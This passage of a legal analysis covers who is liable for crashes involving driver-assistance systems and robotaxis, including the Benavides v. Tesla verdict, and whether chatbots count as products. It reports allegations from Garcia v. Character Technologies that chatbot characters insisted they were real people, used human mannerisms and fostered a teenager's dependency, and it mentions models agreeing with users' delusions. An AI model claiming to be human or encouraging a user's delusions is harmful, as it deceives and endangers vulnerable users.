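D could avoid paying anything, whatever the percentages, by showing that somebody else's conduct was the sole proximate cause of the crash. This defense is difficult because most accidents have several causes, and the law allows more than one of them to be a proximate cause. D would have to show that the late braking made no difference, or that the other person's conduct was so extraordinary that it would be unfair to hold D responsible. A supervisor deliberately steering at P would probably be extraordinary enough, but a supervisor looking at a phone would not, because D should have expected that.

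The same reasoning applies to misuse. Robertson explains that manufacturers generally must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse when they design a product. A driver who ignores the manual may be at fault, but the manufacturer can also be liable if it should have foreseen the misuse and could have prevented it at reasonable cost.

A misuse can become more foreseeable over time. Tesla's early monitoring system measured pressure on the steering wheel, and a company began selling a small weight called Autopilot Buddy that drivers could attach to the wheel to reduce the warnings. NHTSA told the seller to stop in June 2018, but versions were still on sale at Amazon more than three years later. Tesla might have argued that the first driver to use the weight was misusing the system in an unforeseeable way, but that argument would have been hard to make about another driver by 2019.

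A maker can also argue that some misuse is tolerable if the product improves safety overall. Brad Templeton, a writer on automated driving whom Robertson quotes, imagines that 90 percent of drivers supervise Autopilot properly and are 50 percent safer, while the other 10 percent supervise badly and are twice as dangerous. If 50 percent safer means half as many crashes, total crashes fall to 65 percent of their original level.

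That is a good reason to keep the product on the market, but a poor defense to a claim that the car should have had a better driver monitor. If a camera could make the careless drivers behave like the careful ones, it would prevent nearly a quarter of the remaining crashes, bringing crashes down to 50 percent. Whether the maker should have installed the camera depends on what it costs and how well it works.

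### Why supervisors stop watching

Researchers knew about the problem of inattentive supervisors long before anyone sold a partly automated car. In a 1983 article on industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator gets less practice but has to step in under the worst conditions.

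In 2013 Google let ordinary employees commute in cars with an experimental highway-driving system, and filmed them. One worked on a laptop, another put on makeup, and a third fell asleep for 27 minutes at 60 mph. Nobody crashed, but Google gave up on systems that relied on a human supervisor and concentrated on driverless ones. The trial shows that a developer knew about such behavior more than a decade ago, which is relevant to awareness under section 8. It was a company trial without a comparison group, so it can't establish how common the behavior is.

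Controlled experiments support the same conclusion. Robertson cites a simulator study by Niklas Strand and colleagues (2014) in which drivers with more automation were less likely to stop in time when a vehicle braked. Neville Stanton and Mark Young (2005) found that drivers were less aware of their situation while using active cruise control. In aviation and process control, too, more automation tends to improve routine performance but make it harder for people to recover when something fails.

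One explanation is that drivers normally learn from their small mistakes. Someone who looks away too long drifts toward the lane marking, gets a fright and looks up. If the car corrects the drift, the driver gets no fright and may look away for longer next time.

According to Robertson, people need at least two to three seconds just to acknowledge that a warning calls for action. Drivers using Level 1 or Level 2 systems may also take up to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than manual drivers, which is a long time in P's case.

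In the version where P was 120 feet ahead, the model began braking 2.5 seconds after P stepped out, a second later than an attentive driver would have. The car could have stopped in time only if someone had braked within 1.75 seconds. A supervisor who is 1.5 seconds slower than the attentive driver would have braked half a second after the model did. A supervisor who is half a second slower than that driver would still have hit P, but at about 15 mph instead of the 26 mph at which the car hit P when the model braked.

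Supervisors also have to notice that the machine is failing. If the taxi normally brakes after 1.5 seconds, nothing looks wrong until then, and the supervisor has a quarter of a second left. A supervisor who braked whenever in doubt would avoid this problem but would do much of the driving, and passengers would get the needless stops that D was trying to prevent.

O therefore has a decent argument that its supervisor's phone made no difference. P would reply that an attentive supervisor might have noticed P at the curb and slowed down before P stepped out. If the jury accepts O's argument and finds nothing else wrong with O's conduct, O's share falls from 35 percent to zero. Dividing all the responsibility between D and P in the same 40-to-25 ratio would make D about 62 percent responsible and P about 38 percent.

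### The moral crumple zone

Juries may not work through the timing, because a person looking at a phone is easy to blame and it takes an expert to explain why a neural network braked a second late. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human's position in such a system a "moral crumple zone". In her metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, protecting the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

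Robertson applies the idea to partly automated cars. Makers advertise the automation in ways that encourage drivers to relax, then say after a crash that the driver was always responsible. She calls this a double bind and argues that holding only the driver liable misdescribes current law and is bad policy. Product liability law already allows a jury to hold the maker liable and to reduce the award for the driver's fault. Makers are also often better able to prevent the harm, since they can install a camera or restrict where the system works. Robertson wants courts to judge the human and the machine as one system when allocating liability.

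Makers can reasonably argue that drivers who turn on a Level 2 system have accepted the duty to watch the road, usually after repeated warnings, and can turn it off if watching is too tedious. If the law excused these drivers, more of them would stop watching. The argument is even stronger for paid safety supervisors, because watching is their whole job.

So the supervisor can be at fault, but the developer may still be at fault too, because a developer who knows that people tire of watching has its own duty to plan for it. No one can usefully accept a duty to react faster than people can. And because P accepted nothing, an agreement among D, O and the supervisor about who should watch can't take away P's claim against D.

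*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a House subcommittee, describes a company that planned to let customers play video games at the wheel but wouldn't commit to taking responsibility for crashes that happened while they played. The argument that drivers accepted a duty to watch fails in that case, because the company would be telling them they didn't have to.

### How people divide the blame

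Experiments on blame only partly support Elish's metaphor. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. One was driving and the other could intervene. When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the one that made it more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not put enough pressure on the makers of shared-control cars, and that federal safety rules might be necessary.

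Two later experiments that Robertson describes found the opposite tendency. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) told participants that a car had asked its driver to take over and that the driver had failed because of their own errors. Participants still tended to blame the automation more. They also thought that victims should receive more money for a crash caused by automation than for one caused by a person. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2022) tested sitting judges, who assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver and awarded more compensatory damages when the vehicle had caused the accident autonomously.

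The judges' result is easy to reconcile with Awad's, because judges who compare an autonomous vehicle with a human driver aren't dividing blame between a machine and a person who was supposed to supervise it. D could therefore do worse if its taxi is empty than if an inattentive supervisor is on board, even if the model makes the same mistake. Liu and Du's result is harder to explain. Robertson suggests that their participants may have doubted that anyone can reasonably take over a car at a moment's notice.

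All three experiments used short written scenarios, without experts or opposing lawyers. The jury in *Benavides* heard a full case and found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. That split fits Awad's finding, but it would also fit if the driver really was twice as much to blame.

### Rules for handing over control

Clearer rules about when the human is responsible would leave less to a jury's instincts. Widen and Koopman propose a statute that defines four operating modes. In conventional mode, the person drives and is responsible. In autonomous mode, the computer driver has primary responsibility. Testing mode is for systems still under development. Responsibility is hardest to assign in supervisory mode, in which a person watches the computer drive.

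Two of their rules matter most when responsibility is shared. According to Koopman, the car needs effective driver monitoring, and the person has to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know they should. If O's taxi had no working monitor, its supervisor's inattention would be a much weaker excuse for D. If P had stood in plain view in the road for ten seconds, the supervisor should have braked without waiting for an alarm.

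Widen and Koopman would also give a person a ten-second grace period after a computer hands over control. A driver who fails to prevent a crash in that time would not ordinarily be contributorily negligent. Under United Nations Regulation 157, a car with automated lane-keeping must similarly wait, normally for at least ten seconds, after asking the driver to take over before it starts an emergency stop.

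Ten seconds is a sensible compromise for a fixed takeover period. EE World Online describes an experiment in which Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers to take over at random intervals during normal motorway driving. Even with no emergency, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and they took longer if they had been doing something else. At 60 mph, a car covers 880 feet in ten seconds and more than 2,200 feet in 25.7. A fixed period gives the fastest drivers more time than they need and the slowest too little, but it is much easier to apply than an argument about how quickly a particular driver should have recovered.

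Manufacturers could object that ten seconds of immunity encourages drivers to take their time. The driver's duty to intervene when the danger is obvious partly addresses that concern. Manufacturers could also reduce their liability by designing cars that signal earlier when they need help, or that can stop safely without it.

The grace period would have no effect in P's case, because the model sent no request for help. For failures like that, a jury would still have to decide under the statute what a reasonable supervisor would have noticed.

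### Pedestrians who rely on the machine

P's own share raises a different problem, because a pedestrian who believes that a robotaxi will always stop has less reason to wait for the light. Economists have long studied accidents that either side could prevent, and *Automatorts* (Talley, 2019) extends their usual model to automated vehicles. Human drivers choose how careful to be from moment to moment, while the owner of an automated vehicle depends on care built into the design beforehand. In Talley's model, the system drives flawlessly in the situations it was designed for and erratically in any others.

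A simplified example shows how liability rules affect both sides. Suppose that waiting for the light costs a pedestrian $2 worth of time, and that careful design costs a taxi company $2 per encounter:

| Who takes care | Expected injury cost | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Taxi company only | $5 | $2 | $7 |
| Pedestrian only | $4 | $2 | $6 |
| Both | $1 | $4 | $5 |

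The best outcome is for both the company and the pedestrian to take care. If the company pays for every injury whatever the pedestrian did, it will design carefully, but the pedestrian gains nothing financially by waiting, so the total cost is $7 instead of $5. This is Talley's objection to strict liability with no defense for the victim's negligence. A negligence rule solves the problem because the company takes care to avoid liability, and the pedestrian, who then bears any remaining loss, waits for the light.

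Talley finds that strict liability can also work if the victim's negligence counts as a defense. In this example, though, the defense must reduce damages by more than 40 percent to change the victim's decision. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a carefully designed taxi faces an expected injury cost of $5, while waiting costs $2. A 25 percent reduction in damages would cost the pedestrian only $1.25 on average, so stepping out would still be cheaper than waiting.

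These calculations assume that money fully makes up for an injury, but as with the compensation fund, the fear of being hit probably matters much more to pedestrians than the rules on damages. The more realistic concern is that pedestrians will take less care because they think the taxi is safe, and they might be right. If better software reduced the expected injury cost from $5 to $1 when the pedestrian steps out, and from $1 to 20 cents when the pedestrian waits, waiting would save only 80 cents and cost $2. Stepping out would then no longer be careless, at least if it didn't delay the passengers or endanger the car behind.

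But the standard can also become stricter. If the taxi is erratic at dusk and the expected cost of stepping out is $15, waiting saves $14 instead of $4, and pedestrians should be more careful around it than around a human driver. Talley likewise concludes that the care the law should expect of victims could go up or down depending on the situation.

A stricter or looser standard makes sense only if people can tell which cars are automated. Roof-mounted lidar makes many robotaxis easy to recognize, but Talley expects sensors to become harder to see as makers build them into the bodywork. P would also have to know what the taxi was bad at. D may have had test results on late braking at dusk, but P could at most have seen that the taxi had a sensor on its roof.

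## What courts have done in driver-assistance crashes

No jury seems to have decided a case quite like P's, in which a trained model braked late while a company's supervisor was on board. The closest case to reach a verdict is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a Florida jury in 2025 divided the blame for a pedestrian's death between the driver, who was reaching for his phone, and Tesla, whose software was steering the car.

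### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee crashed his Tesla Model S on the roughly 100-mile drive home from Boca Raton to Key Largo. He had bought the car about three months earlier and used Autopilot, its Level 2 driver-assistance system, for most of his driving. According to the pretrial order of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, McGee was approaching a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light on Card Sound Road, which has two lanes and very little lighting. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

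McGee then dropped his phone and reached for it on the floor. The car ran through the intersection and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away.

The car's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm about them. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off, showing a visual alert but no reason.

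McGee's car probably had room to stop. At one point its data put the stop sign 61 meters (about 200 feet) ahead, and Tesla's reconstruction placed the Tahoe roughly 137 feet beyond the sign. At the braking rate assumed for the taxi in P's case, a car traveling at 62 mph stops in about 184 feet. If McGee's car had braked hard at that moment, it would have stopped before the sign. An alarm would have helped less, because McGee would have had only about 1.7 seconds to sit up and start braking in time to avoid the Tahoe. If he had taken 2.5 seconds, he would still have hit it at about 39 mph.

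Autopilot locked an inattentive driver out for the rest of the trip after three warnings from its steering-wheel monitor, but the driver could end the lockout by shifting into Park and back into Drive. McGee had 23 lockouts in three months, or about one per commute, and on average he was using Autopilot again within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout. According to Tesla, the car registered his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, when he was also reaching for the phone.

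Tesla said that McGee had disabled the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot was still controlling the car and that its braking should have worked. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the pedal 20 percent of the way, and that McGee never pressed it further. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. The judge left the dispute to the jury, and the verdict does not show how the jury resolved it.

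### What the judge let the jury decide

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on which claims could go to trial and dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car departed from its intended design. They had asked her to let the claim proceed because mistakes in developing AI software might be manufacturing defects and experts had not yet settled how to classify them. She called this argument "specious" and said that new and complex technology did not relieve the plaintiffs of their burden of proof. Her ruling supports treating ordinary learned failures as design defects. But nobody had shown her a written requirement that the software failed to meet, or a corrupted file, so she did not have to decide whether either would make the failure a manufacturing defect.

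She also dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and there was no evidence that Benavides or Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. That rule would defeat the same claim by almost any bystander, including P.

The failure-to-warn claim survived. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious, especially to a driver who described the system as a "copilot". The messages on the car's display told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel but not what might happen if he didn't, so she treated them as instructions, not warnings. The owner's manual did warn of serious injury and death. McGee's testimony established that he had not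 read it, which would normally defeat the claim. But the manual was on the car's touchscreen, and an expert said it was hard to find, so a jury could blame Tesla for his not reading it.

The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, it did too little to keep them attentive, and it failed to brake or sound an alarm for obstacles it had detected. Their experts were Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems.

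Moore proposed that each lockout should have lasted a week. Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of all the later ones, so nobody could know whether McGee would have had Autopilot that night. Judge Bloom found this persuasive but not a reason to exclude Moore's testimony. She reasoned that McGee would either have lost Autopilot or driven more attentively to keep it, and either would have made the crash less likely. She added that Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension, which made it hard for the company to say there was no evidence that one would work. The subsequent-repair rule often keeps evidence of such changes from a jury, but a judge may consider it when deciding whether an expert can testify.

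The claim about braking was harder for Cummings to support. She could not say how Tesla should have designed the system to decide when to brake, and testified that Tesla's engineers would have to answer that. This would have been a serious gap in Texas, but Florida's consumer-expectations test does not require an alternative design. She relied on video from the car showing which obstacles it had detected, and on Tesla's public statements about what its cars could do.

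Cummings also couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking system had failed independently. The plaintiffs said the connection between the two systems was opaque because complex algorithms ran them. Judge Bloom did not require them to resolve this before trial. This opacity would have counted against the plaintiffs in most states, but it did them little harm in Florida.

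She was stricter about some other testimony, excluding Moore's opinion that it was dangerous to sell cars with "beta" software because he had not explained what the label meant or why such software was riskier.

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Experts on both sides agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided it, and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed to do so than Tesla. Judge Bloom answered that an injury can have several proximate causes. There was evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers, including McGee, complacent, and that Tesla could have foreseen this. If the jury accepted that evidence, McGee's inattention was partly caused by the design, and Tesla could not use it to escape liability altogether.

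Judge Bloom also allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Florida allows them against carmakers only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other companies restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors did so, and Tesla's expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla put off fixing the problems so that its cars could collect more data for improving the software. Bloom said a jury could find that Tesla had disregarded human life to develop its product and maximize profit. Other developers have the same temptation, because a strict geographic limit would deprive them of useful training data from unusual roads.

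### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The full compensatory award was about $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and the rest for Benavides' death. Tesla has to pay only its own percentage:

$129 million × 0.33 = about $42.6 million

McGee's share is about $86 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that he had already settled a separate suit, so he was not a defendant, and that the plaintiffs cannot collect his share from Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, more than four fifths of what Tesla owes.

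Later that month, Tesla (2025) filed a post-trial motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or at least reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

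Tesla's best argument about the design is that no car in 2019 would have stopped for an object outside its lane while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Its expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo toward the side of a parked Tahoe at night, at about McGee's speed, and Tesla says the tests showed that none of them could have avoided the crash. The expert left the cars' driver-assistance features off, on the theory that McGee had overridden his, so the tests are less useful if the jury thought Autopilot's braking should have been working.

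The argument is much weaker against the other two claims. Tesla complains that no car in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted, but the plaintiffs needed only one missing feature that would have prevented the crash. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable highways. Tesla says this comparison is unfair because the General Motors system let drivers take their hands off the wheel and therefore needed tighter limits. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its own manual told them to avoid.

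On causation, Tesla points out that people drop phones in ordinary cars too, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed anyway. The plaintiffs answer that a driver whose car is not steering itself has to look up more often to stay in the lane. This is plausible, and they had to prove only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause. McGee's record strengthens their argument, because he relied on Autopilot enough to receive a warning about every ten miles.

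Tesla also says the jury heard prejudicial evidence about other crashes, Elon Musk's predictions and the company's handling of the crash data. Judge Bloom had found no bad faith in how Tesla handled the data, but the plaintiffs' lawyers presented it to the jury as a cover-up. This could justify a new trial, although appeals courts usually give trial judges considerable latitude over evidence.

The braking claim could matter more on appeal than it did at trial. Tesla argues that it should get a new trial if the evidence was insufficient for even one of the theories the jury heard, because nobody can tell which one the jury accepted. If the appeals court agrees and finds the braking evidence insufficient, the plaintiffs could lose the whole verdict despite good evidence about the lockouts.

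The punitive damages seem the part of the award most likely to be reduced. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, after finding that the system was state of the art and complied with industry and regulatory standards. Tesla says the federal courts must follow that decision. Judge Bloom distinguished it because the record in *Banner* was less developed and apparently contained no evidence that Tesla had known of the danger or could have fixed it.

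Florida law also generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million is below three times the full award of $129 million but above three times Tesla's share. Tesla says its share is the right starting point and that the US Constitution requires an even lower figure. It also considers the compensatory award excessive, partly because the jury gave Angulo $70 million after the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. Depending on which of these arguments succeed, Tesla would owe:

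| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85 million |
| Full award cut to $69 million, no punitive damages | $22.8 million | none | $23 million |

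The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), another Chinese news report, they asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap, arguing that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation. A Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March.

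### Whether the jury judged the trained behavior

Marquette Law School interprets the verdict to mean that the jury agreed with the claims about where drivers could use Autopilot and how well it kept them attentive. Both claims concern choices made by people at Tesla, who decided that shifting into Park would end a lockout, that Autopilot would work on Card Sound Road, and that a steering-wheel sensor would suffice instead of a driver-facing camera. A jury can judge those decisions without knowing anything about neural networks. The alternatives are easy to describe and resemble P's options of asking for a better monitor for O's supervisor or a narrower operational design domain for the taxis.

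The failure to brake came closer to learned behavior, but it is unclear how much of it was learned. Moore thought the likely reasons included the Tahoe's angle, poor lighting and visual noise, which can confuse a trained vision system. Tesla, however, said it had designed the braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. If that was the reason, the failure came from a limit its engineers had chosen. Either explanation is possible because much of Autopilot was still hand-written code in 2019. Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiffs did not have to prove which one was right.

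As evidence about training, Cummings cited a statement, which she attributed to the owner's manual, that only barriers on or near freeways and highways would be labeled for the car's vision system to recognize. Such labels are part of the data that trains a vision system. Cummings argued that Tesla should not have let the car drive itself on roads for which the company had not labeled the obstacles. If she had argued instead that Tesla should have labeled more pictures from rural roads, retrained the system and tested it, she would have had to show what a different training run would have produced, which is the problem P has with D's model.

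This was a clever way to use a gap in training data, because the alternative design became a geographic limit. Tesla could have imposed that limit with location data the car already had, without training another model. P could try the same argument if D's records show very few pedestrians at dusk, but D would have a better answer if the taxis were still safer at dusk than the human drivers who would replace them.

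*Benavides* is therefore weak evidence that design-defect law fits trained behavior, and much better evidence that plaintiffs can often win without raising that question. In a state that requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design, the braking claim might have failed, but the claims about lockouts and road limits would probably have gone to trial. It is fair to hold Tesla liable for not using a longer lockout, which was a cheap precaution. But a company that pays damages because of its lockouts has a reason to improve the lockouts, and not much reason to improve the software that failed to brake for a parked car.

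### The other Tesla cases

| Case | People hurt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu, California | Driver | Verdict for Tesla, April 2023 |
| Molander, California | Driver and two passengers | Verdict for Tesla, October 2023 |
| Huang, California | Driver | Settlement, April 2024 |
| Benavides, Florida | Two pedestrians | Verdict against Tesla, August 2025 |
| Arizona highway death | Pedestrian | Settlement, June 2026 |
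| Mendoza, California | Driver and passenger | Settlement, September 2026 |

Tesla won its first two Autopilot trials. In one case, Justine Hsu's Model S had swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles street. Tesla's manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. In the other, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect. That verdict offers little guidance on trained behavior, which is usually a matter of design.

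Walter Huang's family might have had a better case that Autopilot's driving was defective. In 2018 his Model X steered out of its lane on a California highway and hit a concrete barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered toward the barrier because of its limitations, and that Huang had not responded because he was distracted. A jury would have had to consider why the software followed the wrong path, but Tesla settled just before trial.

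The Arizona case also raised the question of learned behavior. In November 2023 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced assistance system, killed a woman who had stopped on an interstate to help at an earlier crash. The low sun was shining toward the car's cameras. A plaintiff could have argued about how Tesla had trained the system for glare, whether the system should have had another kind of sensor, or whether it should have shut off when its cameras had poor visibility. Tesla settled before a jury heard these arguments.

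Genesis Mendoza died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck at about 70 mph. The truck was parked across the lanes of a California highway at the scene of an earlier accident. His brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was badly hurt. The crash was close to the kind of blatant failure that suits the malfunction doctrine, but it happened at about four in the morning, and Mendoza was supposed to be watching the road.

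According to IT之家, the judge in the Mendoza case dismissed a concealment claim in May 2025 but allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim based on the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public statements. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had lost their misrepresentation claim because they had not relied on anything Tesla said. Mendoza was a Tesla driver, so his family could argue that he had believed the company. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms.

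Customers can also sue over advertising when there has been no crash, though a class action of this kind would not help an injured pedestrian. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring such claims as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

Tesla's two defense verdicts and one loss are too few to separate the effect of who was hurt, a driver or a bystander, from the effect of the evidence. Marquette Law School points out that a driver who was 67 percent to blame would recover nothing under the comparative-fault rules of most states. But the victims in *Molander* included two passengers, and they still lost. California has no cutoff for a driver's share of fault, so Tesla had some reason to settle with the Huang and Mendoza families.

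A suit over a crash in Katy, Texas, may be harder for the plaintiffs to win. A Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old resident. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that, according to the NTSB, the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee never pressed his accelerator beyond 20 percent. Tesla cannot use the NTSB's report in court, but it can try to prove the same thing from the car's log.

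The plaintiffs might have a stronger argument about the accelerator than about Autopilot. Tesla's manual for the 2019 Model S described a feature that reduces acceleration when the car detects an object in its immediate path. If the Model 3 had the same feature, the plaintiffs could ask why it did not work with a house ahead. The case would still be about learned behavior if the software failed to recognize the house, but it would be about Tesla's design choice if the company had programmed the feature to let drivers override it by pressing the pedal to the floor.

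### When there is no driver to blame

A driverless taxi has no human driver to share the fault, as McGee did. If a jury valued the same injuries at $129 million and found only the company at fault, the company would owe the full amount, three times what Tesla owes in compensatory damages. Marquette Law School regards the punitive award as a warning to Tesla as it expands its Robotaxi business, from which it eventually aims to remove drivers.

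But removing the driver also removes the plaintiffs' easiest arguments, because there is nobody to monitor or lock out of the system, and the operator decides which roads the taxi uses. Plaintiffs would often have to argue about how the model drove, which the *Benavides* plaintiffs could mostly avoid. They could still look for mistakes by remote workers or a careless decision to send the taxis out in bad weather.

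No injury suit against Waymo, Cruise or Tesla's robotaxi service seems to have reached a jury verdict. Oscar Nilsson's suit and the Cruise dragging claim both settled. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo after a passenger opened the door of a stopped taxi into her path. She alleged the taxi had stopped where it shouldn't have and Waymo's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. Waymo could argue that the passenger was partly at fault. Defendants in other driverless cases may be able to blame a driver following behind, or a pedestrian who crossed against the light.

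The companies have good reason to settle. Settling all 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record for an average of $100,000 each would cost about $18 million. That is a modest price to keep a jury from examining the model that drives the whole fleet, although a few very serious injuries could raise it considerably.

Confidential settlements usually hide the amount paid, but withholding the evidence may matter more. Documents and test results often remain under confidentiality orders, so the next plaintiff has to pay experts to repeat the work. This is especially wasteful when thousands of cars run the same software, since an explanation of one crash could help explain others. Regulators can demand some of this information, but their files rarely contain a full argument about whether a better design was available.

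Settlements also make the remaining verdicts less representative. A company will prefer to try the case with the drunk driver and settle the one with the sympathetic victim, so Tesla's wins in 2023 may reflect which cases it tried more than how juries tend to decide such cases. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs' lawyers later told the court that Tesla had rejected their offer to settle for $60 million before trial. Tesla presumably expected to win, or to owe much less than it does now. If it had accepted, there would still be no jury verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash.

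## Chatbots and agents: developers, businesses and users

A family whose son died after months of conversation with a chatbot may first have to persuade a judge that product liability law covers chatbots at all. It also can't point to a road, a speed limit or what a careful human driver would have done, as someone hit by a self-driving car can.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also covers things such as electricity when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A car is plainly a product, whatever software it runs, but a chatbot's status is less clear because it reaches its user as words on a screen.

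The best-known American ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to invented characters, and he mostly chose ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and believed that the character he loved was real. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

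The defendants argued that the app was a service, and that words and ideas are not products. Precedent supported the second point, as courts have refused to apply strict liability to *Dungeons & Dragons* books and to video games that allegedly inspired violence. In such cases, judges distinguish the physical product from its content, so a publisher could be strictly liable for a disc that shatters but not for the story on it.

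In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged design defects were the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She drew on a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a case alleging that the app distracted a driver, who then hit someone.

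Most of those complaints concern features that people add or leave out by hand. The mannerisms are a harder case because a language model produces them as words. According to the complaint, characters stuttered, said "uhm" and insisted that they were real people. Everything such a model has learned comes out as words or images, so a strict reading of "expressions within the app" would exclude the failures that training causes.

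On a better reading, the test would be whether the complaint is about behavior that recurs across many conversations. A developer can measure how often its model claims to be human or agrees with a user's delusions, and can train it to do so less, whatever words it uses. A complaint about that kind of behavior looks like a complaint about design, while a complaint about a single sentence looks much more like a complaint about a book. Conway did not adopt this test, but it fits the examples she gave.

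She also declined to decide at that stage whether the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If a later court rules that it is, developers will have a strong defense to any claim based on that output.

The case ended before anyone could test the ruling. A court filing of January 7, 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

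AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the ruling as a sign that existing law is flexible enough for AI. The ruling is limited support for that conclusion, because it is one trial judge's order and she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

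California already has a precedent less favorable to plaintiffs. In October 2023, a state judge threw out the product liability claims in lawsuits over social media addiction but kept a negligence claim, according to the same court's *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024). Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, which don't have to follow a federal judge in Florida. A plaintiff whose product liability claim fails in California could still sue for negligence.

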